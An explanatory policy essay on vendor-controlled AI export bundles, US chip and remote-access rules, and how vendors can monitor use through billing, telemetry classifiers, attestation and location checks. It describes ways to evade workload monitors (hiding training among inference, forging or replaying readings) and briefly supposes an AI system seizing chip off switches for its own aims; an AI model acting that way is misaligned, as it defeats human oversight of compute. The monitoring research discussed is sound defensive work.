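# Vendor-controlled AI export bundles as a means of monitoring end use

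## What is a vendor-controlled AI export, and what is it supposed to achieve?

Advanced AI systems run on specialized chips. American companies design most of the best ones, and the US government restricts which foreign buyers may have them. A company that sells these chips abroad usually loses track of them soon after they ship. If it instead rents out their computing power over a network, it keeps the machines, knows which account is using them, and can close the account. A vendor-controlled AI export is meant to give exporters similar advantages. The vendor, which may be one company or a group, delivers hardware, software and services together and keeps the power to observe, update or withdraw them after delivery.

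Sellers lose track of chips because of how companies trade them. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a chain from the chip designer Nvidia to server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, then to a few large distributors, and finally to many small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for what happens after a resale only if they have "knowledge" that the reseller means to divert the chips, meaning to pass them to a user or a use that the export rules forbid. If a transaction shows warning signs, they must ask questions and may not deliberately look away. A foreign reseller that diverts chips also breaks US law, but US officials may find it impractical to trace the chips through a foreign company's records without help from that company's government. US export controls depend on somebody being able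 to check, after the sale, who has the chips and what they do with them, but as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, the controls provide no way to do this.

### The AI stack and five ways to export it

The AI stack is the industry's term for the layers of a working AI system. From the bottom up, they are the chips and the servers that hold them, the data center and its network, the cloud software that shares the machines among customers, the AI models, and the applications that people use, such as a chatbot or a tool for reading medical scans. A vendor can export one layer or all of them, and can keep a little or a lot of control over what it exports.

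The least controlled form is the outright sale, in which the buyer owns the hardware and runs it without the vendor.

A vendor can also sell hardware with a check built in. One kind of check is a license that expires. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a simple design for "offline licensing", in which a chip stops functioning unless it holds an up-to-date digital license. A regulator can then stop a user by declining to issue the next license. Another kind checks the chip's location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip answers with a cryptographic signature that only it can produce, and the server times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a round trip of *t* seconds puts the chip within *ct*/2 of the server, where *c* is the speed of light. A round trip of ten milliseconds, for example, puts the chip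 at most 1,500 kilometers away. Nvidia is developing a system of this kind, and Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a network of timing servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, a small sum for a chip maker. But the check begins only once someone has installed and connected the chip, and an adversary who takes over one of the servers can fake the result.

Even a perfect location check would not identify a chip's user. In a January 2026 analysis, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers it virtually impossible to keep prohibited users from reaching the chips over the internet, even with workable location checks. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a more ambitious idea, in which chips would have to prove to a regulator that their operators were using them legitimately and would shut down if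 they could not. It also warns that criminals, or an AI system pursuing its own aims, might seize the off switch and use it against the infrastructure.

Another form is the sealed appliance, a box of chips, software and models that sits on the buyer's premises while the vendor keeps the administrator's account. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends "AI in a box" products for foreign customers whose demand is too small or uncertain to justify a data center. Some can run air-gapped, with no connection to any outside network. IFP also points to Google's Distributed Cloud, which runs models on the customer's site while limiting the customer's access to the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.

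The vendor keeps more control if it builds or leases a data center in the buyer's country and runs it itself. It keeps the most control if it provides a hosted service from abroad. The buyer then gets a login, and the machines never enter the buyer's country.

The table shows who holds what in each case. Administrator rights are the power to open and close accounts, read system logs and change settings. Update keys are the cryptographic keys a supplier uses to sign new software so that the machine accepts it as genuine. The entries describe typical contracts, but actual terms vary a good deal.

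| Form of export | Title | Physical possession | Administrator rights | Update keys | Legal jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outright sale | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer | Chip maker for the chip's firmware; buyer for the rest | Buyer's country, though US export rules still cover resale |
| Sale with a license or location check | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer, except over the check | Chip maker for firmware and the check; buyer for the rest | As for an outright sale |
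| Sealed appliance | Buyer, or vendor under a lease | Buyer | Vendor | Vendor, over a network or by a visit | Buyer's country over the box; vendor's country over the vendor |
| Vendor-run data center in the buyer's country | Vendor or a local owner | Vendor's staff, on the buyer's soil | Vendor | Vendor | Both countries |
| Hosted service from abroad | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor's country and the country where the machines stand |

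Legal ownership is a poor guide to who controls a data center. A local investor may own every server in the building and still be unable to log in to one. The buyer may also be surprised by which government has authority over the operator. Because an operator's home government can give it orders, Yi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, checked where the operators of 775 data center projects outside the United States came from. They conclude that building data centers at home does not secure a country's digital sovereignty if foreign companies run them. According to IFP, American companies directly operated more than a quarter of the AI data centers built outside the United States as of 2025.

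### Bundling and control are separate things

In policy debates, people tend to conflate bundling with control, though a vendor can do either without the other. Bundling means supplying several layers of the AI stack at once, and control means keeping power over those layers after supplying them.

A vendor can sell a full bundle and still have very little control over it. An air-gapped machine may include everything from chips to applications, but once the vendor's technicians leave, nobody outside the building can see what it is doing. If the vendor also hands over the administrator account, it keeps no control over any part of the stack. Chinese firms already sell all-in-one machines of roughly this type, with open models included.

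The best example of control without bundling is what happened to Anthropic, an American AI developer, in June 2026, as described in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). On June 12 the US Commerce Department required the company to obtain a license before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone, including Americans. Businesses that used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time. Anthropic had kept control of only one layer, the model, but that was enough to cut off users around the world within days. International access to the more widely used model returned on July 1.

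The distinction matters because a good deal of American export policy has rested on the hope that selling one layer will lead buyers to adopt the others. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) traces this hope to the Chinese company Huawei's success in selling 5G telephone networks. A country that buys Huawei's 5G equipment must also use its 5G software, because the two are tightly integrated. AI chips, however, are general-purpose, so a buyer can run any model on them. Dean Ball, the main staff author of the executive order behind the American AI Exports Program, has conceded that the United States might help pay for data centers abroad that end up running Chinese models. A buyer can replace parts of a bundle as soon as it is delivered unless the vendor keeps some way to prevent this.

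So the proposal is for a vendor-controlled bundle, with several layers supplied together and the vendor still in charge of them.

### What supporters expect from it

Supporters say such exports would let the vendor monitor use, remotely disable the system or a user's access, and make users comply with safety rules.

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim (2023) made an early version of the argument, before anyone was discussing export packages. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* observed that chip controls are necessarily blunt because no one can recall a chip after export or govern how its owner uses it. A few chips may be harmless, but a buyer can accumulate enough to build something harmful. Rented computing power cannot be accumulated this way, and the provider knows how much each customer is using and can reduce or end that use at any time. Egan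 and Heim therefore opposed a blanket ban on Chinese use of American cloud services and preferred to monitor the heaviest users closely.

By August 2025, RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) had proposed renting chips to China instead of selling them. It argues that chips sold to China are "gone forever", while rented ones stay in the physical possession of companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. It adds that buyers replace their chips only every three or four years, while rental contracts come up for renewal far more often, and each renewal is a chance to set new terms. Renting also brings in more money, because the chip maker gets paid for the chip and the cloud company then gets paid for its use.

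IFP applies similar reasoning to the rest of the world. In its response to a Commerce Department request for comments on the export program, it asked the government to accept US-operated cloud services as a form of export, whether the machines are in the customer's country or elsewhere. American companies that run the infrastructure can verify customers' identities, keep records of basic usage patterns and revoke access. Security is the last of the four reasons IFP lists. The others are that cloud services are quick to set up, easy to scale, and "sticky", meaning that customers keep paying for them and find it hard to leave. IFP counts this as an advantage over Chinese competitors, though buyers might see it as lock-in.

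AI Frontiers explains the safety function most clearly. A provider that runs the machines could spot a prohibited activity, such as a very large training run, and stop it. A customer who uses a model through the provider without receiving the weights also cannot retrain the model to remove its safeguards. On this view, including an American model in the package would achieve little if the customer also received its weights.

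This is plausible, but renting alone does not prevent diversion, and IFP admits in a footnote that Chinese entities can still reach cloud computing remotely. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) gives examples. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips through a data center in Indonesia, and the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay a cloud company in Japan $1.2 billion for the use of 15,000 chips. The operators could know whom they were serving, but these customers were paying them and no US rule at the time prohibited serving them. Renting lets the operator see who is using a chip, which helps the United States only if the operator is answerable to the US government or has its own reasons to care who the users are. IFP therefore specifies cloud services that American companies operate.

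### Preferring such exports, or allowing no others

In the modest version of the proposal, governments would favor vendor-controlled exports over outright sales. IFP takes this position. It wants the government to prioritize US-operated cloud in countries that are not close American allies, with help from federal financing. But it would leave small chip exports nearly unrestricted. It also lists security conditions for packages that give foreign buyers direct access to large amounts of computing power, which implies that it expects some buyers to get that access.

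A recent US rule also favors American companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of advanced chips, issued it in November 2026, the same month the department chose 33 consortia for its export program, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which US agencies now write in place of "AI" under an executive order. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Chips going to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if certain reports are filed. An American cloud company opening a data center in Malaysia can therefore get chips more easily than a Malaysian company buying the same ones.

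The strong version would permit only exports that the vendor continues to control. None of these authors defends it for the whole world. RAND comes closest, since it would replace all chip sales with rentals, but its proposal covers only China. AI Frontiers gives the best argument for going further, which is that controlled deals lose much of their security value if large sales of hardware without such controls continue, because a customer who dislikes supervision can just buy the hardware. Yet it asks for "carefully structured" exports or rentals rather than a ban, and its concern is mostly with countries outside the circle of close allies.

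### Seeing, acting, and being willing

Either version works only if the vendor can see how customers use the system, can act on what it sees, and is willing to do both.

A vendor needs a connection, or at least regular visits, to see how its system is used, so an air-gapped appliance almost by definition prevents monitoring. Where there is a connection, the vendor may already collect some of this information. Egan and Heim note that cloud companies count chip-hours for billing, and that anyone can convert chip-hours into a total number of computing operations. That total shows the size of a job but not its purpose.

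To act, a vendor needs administrator rights, update keys or possession of the machines. Anthropic plainly had the means in June 2026, but it lacked the precision to cut off only the users the order targeted, so others lost service too.

Willingness gets the least attention of the three and may be the hardest to secure. Tan writes that cloud providers are technically able to monitor what their customers run but generally say that they do not, partly to protect customers' privacy. Vendors also have a commercial reason for reluctance, because the stickiness that IFP praises gives them a steady income from each customer, which they lose if they cut that customer off. A government can override this reluctance with a license condition or a direct order, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic, but the customer's access then depends on the government's judgment as well as the vendor's.

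## How far do US rules and programs favor vendor-controlled exports?

As of December 2026, neither the US program that promotes bundled AI exports nor the separate rules that restrict advanced chip sales are built around vendor control. The executive order behind the program does not stop an American company from selling a complete AI package outright to a buyer in Germany, without monitoring or controlling it afterward. The chip rules do favor American data center operators in five countries, but based on where a company is headquartered, regardless of what it can monitor or switch off.

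### A program that promotes bundles

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program with Executive Order 14320 in July 2025. Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* lists the program's goals as advancing American leadership in AI and reducing other countries' dependence on technology from foreign adversaries. The program only incidentally serves the separate goal of monitoring customers.

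The Commerce Department invited proposals from April to June 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), each package had to include AI hardware, data pipelines and labeling systems, models, security measures, and applications for particular uses. The executive order counts cloud services as part of the hardware layer, so a vendor can offer rented computing power instead of machines. Cassidy Levy Kent's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) explains that a consortium can have any number of members, but one of them, the "anchor member", must lead it.

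The security layer covers the security of the models and systems themselves, so a vendor could protect a model very well against theft and still learn nothing about what the customer does with it. Two other requirements in the order are more closely related to control. A proposal must comply with US export controls and end-user policies, which exporters must do anyway, and it must explain which companies will build, own and operate the data centers. A vendor can meet the second requirement by naming the buyer as owner and operator.

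Neither the order nor the department's announcements of the program require a vendor to keep any control after delivery. That requirement would have to come from the detailed terms of a designation or from the export license for a particular deal.

Consortia submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In mid-November the Commerce Department designated the first 33 packages. As Stan describes it, American commercial diplomats will now offer these to foreign governments and companies from a "menu", and the vendors get help with federal financing and faster export control reviews. Salesforce's package, for example, runs on the company's own cloud architecture on US infrastructure, which should leave Salesforce with a good deal of control. But Salesforce normally sells software this way and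 would probably have offered the same thing without the program.

Since November 30, companies have also been able to submit "on-demand" applications for support for a single deal, which do not have to cover the full stack. This is a large concession for anyone who hoped the program would make foreign buyers take American models along with American chips. It matters less for monitoring, because control does not depend on bundling.

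Two criticisms of the program seem to me fair enough to need an answer.

One concern is that the government is speeding up license reviews in a department that also promotes the exports under review. Defenders can reply that the exports are still reviewed, and that the Departments of State, War and Energy have a say in which packages win designation.

The other criticism is that officials are promising buyers more control than vendor-controlled exports would give them. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, described the program as sharing "a trusted, sovereign AI stack with the world". A buyer who hears "sovereign" will expect to be in charge of the system, which conflicts with letting the vendor observe and withdraw it. Commerce's cutoff of Anthropic's models two months later probably made that promise less credible. Supporters of vendor control might answer that designation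 is discretionary, so the department could give priority for financing and fast reviews to packages that the vendor will keep running. That would be the modest version of the proposal, and it would not need a new law.

### The November 2026 rule, step by step

The chip rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it applies even though the public can still comment on it until January 19, 2027.

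BIS's interim final rule on remote access addresses a gap that BIS had left open. The law firm Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces the gap to a 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, in which BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in another country. The new rule narrows this position without overturning it, by regulating the movement and use of the chips but not the rental itself.

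The main provision is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. It requires an exporter to get a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere abroad if the exporter knows that the data center will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent company is in one of those places, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore is included. BIS will decide applications case by case.

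The rule also covers changes of use after export. Suppose a data center in Thailand imports chips to serve local banks, and two years later takes on a large Chinese customer. The chips have not moved, but US regulations treat a change of end use within a foreign country as a transfer, and this transfer needs a license. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that the requirement applies even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale. Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue.

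This provision makes whoever runs the data center responsible for monitoring its customers. If an American cloud company runs it, the vendor does the monitoring. If a Thai company bought the chips outright, that company has to check its own customers and report itself to Washington when one of them requires a license. If the Bureau of Industry and Security finds out that a foreign operator has not done this, it can punish the operator, for instance by cutting off its future supply. The bureau also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries it finds tolerating evasion.

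### What the threshold means in chips

Computing power counts as "significant" above 12,000,000 TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

The newer B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

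4,500 × 8 = 36,000 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips

A data center can therefore let Chinese companies use at most 333 B200s without a license under this section. INF Tech's roughly 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia would total about 83 million TPP at the B200's rating, almost seven times the limit.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how many chips a customer can use at once but not how long it can use them. A customer below the threshold could still do serious work by running its chips for long enough. For example, 758 H100s running for a year at 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed would perform about 10²⁵ operations, the amount of training above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

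It could also try to rent from several data centers at once. The rule partly addresses this by counting "linked" data centers together, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unit. Unconnected data centers run by separate companies would presumably not count as linked, and each company might not know about the other rentals.

### Does the exemption for American companies favor vendor control?

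The separate license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who the data center's customers are, but American companies are exempt. According to Morrison Foerster, the exemption depends on where the final recipient or end user is headquartered, and whoever ships or transfers the chips must report.

In practice, the exemption will often favor vendor-run exports, because the companies best placed to use it are the big American cloud providers. These companies are answerable to the US government, and they usually run their own data centers and keep the administrator rights.

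But a company's headquarters location does not always indicate who has control. The table applies the rule to five arrangements in Malaysia, assuming that the chips are advanced enough to need a license and that no Chinese customer is involved.

| Arrangement | License needed to send the chips? | Does the vendor keep control? |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud company runs its own data center | No, if the reports are filed | Yes |
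| American company owns the data center but gives a local tenant full administrator rights | Probably not | Very little |
| American vendor sells a hospital a sealed appliance and keeps the administrator account | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysian company buys the chips and runs them | Yes | No |
| Malaysian company rents computing power located in the United States | No, since no chips leave the country | Yes |

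In the second and third rows, the exemption does not seem to depend on who controls the system. An American landlord that has given its tenant administrator rights probably qualifies, while a vendor that has kept those rights does not, because its customer is Malaysian. BIS could reward control directly by asking who holds administrator rights and whether the operator can identify its users. Instead it asks about headquarters, which is much easier to check and is often, though not always, a decent proxy for control.

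The last row may be the strongest preference for vendor control in US law, although it isn't written into the November rule. Selling chips to a restricted country requires a license, while renting out chips that stay in the United States generally does not. Section 744.24 covers exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not appear to apply to a Chinese company renting chips in a Virginia data center.

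The exemption applies only to the license requirement for the five countries, so American operators abroad, including those in Malaysia, still need a license under section 744.24 to serve Chinese customers above the threshold.

Outside the five countries, the preference mostly disappears. The rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and no one ever enforced. That rule would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for approved data center companies. Licenses are still required for groups of countries that the US considers risky, including the Gulf states. Washington negotiates large deals with Gulf governments directly, as it did with Qatar in November. In most of Europe, the US now treats outright sales and vendor-run data centers similarly.

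The rescission also removes a planned control on the weights of certain advanced models. Vendors would often have needed permission to give those weights to foreign customers, which would have given them a reason to keep the weights and offer the models as a service. They still have commercial reasons to keep the weights.

### Objections to the rule

In the rule, BIS makes claims about the legal status of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster calls some of these claims "contestable", and operators of those projects can point to the 2009 and 2014 opinions in their defense. BIS argues that the new control is "a logical extension of existing controls", since exporters already needed a license to ship the same chips to the same companies. That is a good argument for having the rule from now on, but a weaker one for treating earlier rentals as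 violations.

A more practical objection concerns an exception for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses what an online shop or social media app shows its users. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. But the chips that run them can also train a language model, so someone has to know what the customer is running, and cloud providers generally say they do not look. An operator could accept the customer's word, or it could start inspecting workloads, which customers may dislike and which may not be easy to do well. The exception thus requires closer monitoring than the rest of the rule, where knowing the customer's identity and the number of chips is mostly enough.

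Local companies also have grounds to complain, since even a Malaysian cloud provider that checks its customers carefully needs a license. BIS would say that the five countries present a higher risk of diversion and that it has more power over American companies. Both points are reasonable, but a rule based on control could let the Malaysian provider earn the same treatment as American companies by accepting the same supervision, which the current rules don't allow.

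It is also unclear how committed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is to the rule. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the text as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is an odd thing for an agency to announce about a rule it will have to enforce.

### What Congress may add

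The Remote Access Security Act would strengthen the legal basis for regulating cloud access by giving the Commerce Department explicit authority over remote use of controlled technology. The House passed it in January 2026, but it is not among the three chip bills that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defense bill. One of those three, the AI Overwatch Act, does contain language on Chinese companies' remote access to chips in overseas data centers, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

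The Chip Security Act is one of the three. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed. The defense bill's final text was not yet public the next day, so none of this is law, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

The act would require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee approved in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted a chip, using techniques feasible on the day the act becomes law. The mechanism could be a location signal from the chip, or a periodic inspection or inventory at the buyer's site. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections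 need not be unannounced, so a smuggler could move things around before inspectors arrive. The Commerce Department could fix this by requiring surprise visits.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has nothing in writing, but Nvidia's work on location checks makes his account easy to believe.

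The act would add a location check to outright sales, which would narrow the security gap between selling chips and running them for the customer. The gap would remain because knowing where a chip is does not reveal who is using it. The act is therefore useful but incomplete for supporters of vendor-run exports, though it may give buyers who want to own their machines the best available argument that outright sales can be safe enough.

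Nvidia has already gone further than the law requires. According to Faisal, it announced on November 30 that specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Nvidia will therefore keep some ability to monitor chips that these customers own.

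## What can a vendor see of how its system is used?

A vendor that runs the machines can usually find out who is paying for them, how much computing the customer does and roughly what kind of work it is. The purpose of the work is much harder to determine. If the vendor also hosts the AI model, it can read what users type and what the model answers, though many business customers want a promise that it won't. A vendor that has sold the machines outright receives only what the buyer's computers send back.

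### Who the customer is

Before opening a large account, a vendor normally collects the customer's registration documents and payment details and checks its name against the US government's lists of barred parties. This proves that a company of that name exists and can pay, but it is much weaker evidence of who controls the company. According to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), anyone can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to uncover what it does and add it to a list. In one reported case, a smuggler used a Malaysian shell company to order 2,400 AI chips from a reseller.

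The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule on remote access requires data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", which goes beyond a name search and includes looking for indirect ownership by persons in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. Many countries' company registers do not show the ultimate owner, so a vendor often has to rely on what the customer declares.

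These checks also burden honest customers. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia, complained that customers who had already passed background checks now face "an entirely new layer of compliance". He added that he fully supported it if it got the products into the right hands.

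Even a thorough check covers only the company that signs the contract. If a cloud company rents 1,000 chips to a broker, the broker may divide them among a dozen start-ups, one of which sells a chatbot to the public. The cloud company knows the broker, but Nvidia, which supplied the chips, may know only the cloud company. The November rule covers computing power provided "to or for" Chinese-headquartered companies, in Morrison Foerster's summary, so it seems to include a Chinese company that rents through a broker. But the license requirement depends on the exporter's knowledge, and the broker has little reason to volunteer the information. A vendor can learn more by writing contracts that require brokers to identify their customers and submit to audits, though it must then trust the brokers' records.

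A vendor can also mistake one customer for many. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which studies how governments could check compliance with AI treaties, advises inspectors to assume that a cloud company's apparently separate customers may all be working for one actor. That actor could divide a job among several accounts or run it in stages under different names.

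### A month on 1,000 chips

Billing and usage records are harder to fake than an identity, because the vendor produces them itself. Take a customer that rents 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 30 days. The vendor bills it for 720,000 chip-hours. If the chips ran on average at 40 percent of their top speed of 989 trillion operations per second, the work they did in those 2,592,000 seconds comes to:

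1,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 10²⁴ operations

The vendor cannot work out the 40 percent from the bill, because a customer pays the same for an idle chip. Chip-hours alone give an upper limit of about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, and the vendor needs telemetry to estimate how far below that limit the customer stayed.

These records show that the customer had about 15.8 million TPP at its disposal, above the 12 million limit in the November rule, so an operator abroad would need a license if the customer were Chinese. The total number of operations is about a tenth of the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so a vendor concerned with that threshold would want to know about the customer's other months and other suppliers. The vendor can also see how use varies over time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists signs of very large training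 runs, including the number of chips, steady use near the peak rate, and particular patterns of communication among chips working on the same job.

But the customer might not have used the month for training at all. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (also called a weight) for each token (a word or piece of a word), while inference, which means running the finished model, takes about two. The customer could therefore have trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens, or used a finished one of the same size to process 7.3 trillion. A company that had a model read and summarize an enormous archive could keep its chips evenly busy all month and receive the same bill as a company training a new model. A public chatbot would be easier to recognize, because demand falls when people are asleep and because writing text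 one token at a time tends to leave much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes numerical precision as an unreliable way to tell training from inference, since developers have trained large models with 8-bit numbers. Some people have hoped to use precision for this on the theory that training needs more digits than inference.

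It is even harder for a vendor to tell whether the purpose was civilian or military. A model that finds damaged buildings in satellite photographs does the same computation for an insurer as for an air force. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, interviewed officials and companies for *Digitizing Export Controls*, which describes a similar problem in manufacturing. Engineers who see a wing spar in person can tell whether it is for a civilian or a military aircraft, but would find it harder to tell from the machine tool's data alone. With AI there may be no physical part to look at, so even an inspector on site would have to ask to see the data or the model's output.

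### Telling training from inference

Researchers have made good progress on the narrower problem of recognizing training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use, once a second. None of these readings exposes the customer's code or data. They recorded about 1,400 runs on nine chip models and built a classifier, a program that sorts the runs into training and everything else. It was right 98.2 percent of the time, missing 1.1 percent of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06 percent of the other work as training.

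A false alarm rate of 3 percent can still produce mostly false alarms. If a cloud company checks 1,000 jobs and 10 of them are training, it should catch nearly all 10, but it will also flag about 30 of the other 990, so three flags in four would be wrong. The company can reduce false alarms by setting a stricter threshold, but it will then miss more training. Training is legal for nearly all customers, so even a correct flag is only a reason to look more closely at a job.

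Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari also devised ways a customer might disguise training, then retrained the classifier to catch them. When they tested it on kinds of disguise it had not been trained on, it caught about 92 percent on average. In the worst case, it caught only 43 percent, because the evader knew how the classifier worked and scattered small model updates among long stretches of inference. Disguised training across several chips was much easier to detect, at 99.6 percent or better, which is encouraging for monitoring a 1,000-chip customer. However, the largest machines in the tests had eight chips, so applying this result to a large cluster is an extrapolation.

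Their optimism has a physical basis. Training on a token requires a forward pass, as in inference, and then a backward pass that takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore uses roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. A customer can spread the extra energy use over time but can't avoid it.

All of this assumes the readings are genuine. A tenant on the vendor's machines can do little to alter the readings, because the tenant does not control the underlying computer. Someone who owns the machine can invent readings, or replay readings recorded during permitted work while doing something else. This is probably the best technical argument for leaving the vendor in charge after delivery. A classifier that works well in a vendor-run data center may be useless on the same chips after an outright sale, unless the chips have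 protected hardware for taking and signing the readings.

Another way to avoid forged readings is to put the sensor outside the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and made five-second recordings. From these they could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models new to their classifier. They then tried four ways of disguising training. An improved version of the classifier caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of them, but between 48 and 88 percent under the fourth, which again mixed small updates with inference. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power when a model updates its parameters raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, which a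 customer in a hurry would notice.

These numbers are impressive, but they come from one chip, and someone has to install and guard the probe. A vendor could do that in its own data center. On a buyer's premises, the vendor would need the buyer's consent and would probably have to visit regularly.

The larger worry is that a vendor could correctly classify every job as training or inference and still not know which ones were dangerous. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that this distinction may stop being a reliable basis for governance, because developers now get better results by giving a finished model more computing time and because small adjustments to an existing model have become more powerful. Training also increasingly includes inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates large numbers of answers and learns from their scores, so much of the training consists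 of running the model.

### Attestation

Attestation guards directly against forgery. The chip measures its own firmware and settings, signs the results with a key that the manufacturer built into it, and sends them to the vendor. The vendor checks the signature and compares the measurements with those of an approved version. If they match, the vendor has good evidence that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it.

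Customers who use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software install a small program, the agent, on their computers, according to Nvidia's May 2026 description. The agent sends readings on power, temperature, use and faults to Nvidia's cloud, and collects the chips' signed reports for daily or on-demand integrity checks. It is read-only, so it cannot change the computer's settings. Nvidia has also published the agent's source code, so suspicious customers can see what it collects.

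The signed reports establish the chip's identity and condition, but they don't identify its user or, in this service, describe the job. They also don't authenticate all the other readings. Rahman and Tajdari argue that a trustworthy system would need to read the counters from a source that the owner can't alter, sign them on the way to the verifier, and prove that no one has replaced the monitoring program. Checking the integrity of a chip's firmware helps, but an owner who controls the rest of the computer could still interfere.

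Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It can collect telemetry from the older Hopper generation, which includes the 1,000 H100s in the example, but their owner could not use the service to prove that they were genuine. Researchers have also shown physical attacks on attestation, so a vendor should put less trust in a signed report from a machine that a buyer can open unsupervised.

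### Location, and what Nvidia offers in late 2026

A location check turns a chip's reply time into a maximum distance, which is more useful in some places than in others. Suppose Nvidia has a timing server in Singapore, and a customer claims that its chips are just across the water in Johor, Malaysia. The server sends a random number for the chip to sign, so that the chip cannot prepare its answer in advance. If the reply arrives 2 milliseconds later, the greatest possible distance, at the speed of light, is:

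300,000 km per second × 0.002 seconds ÷ 2 = 300 km

Hainan, China's southern island, is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore. Light would need at least 13 milliseconds to get there and back, so this chip is not in China. The chip is probably closer than 300 kilometers, because light in optical fiber moves at about two-thirds of its speed in empty space, but the calculation has to allow for faster routes.

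If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,500 kilometers away, a range that includes most of China. The chip might be there, or it might be in Johor on a slow network. An operator can add delay but cannot remove the delay that distance causes, so a fast reply can clear a chip of suspicion. A slow reply proves very little, but the vendor should treat repeated slow replies as a reason to ask questions.

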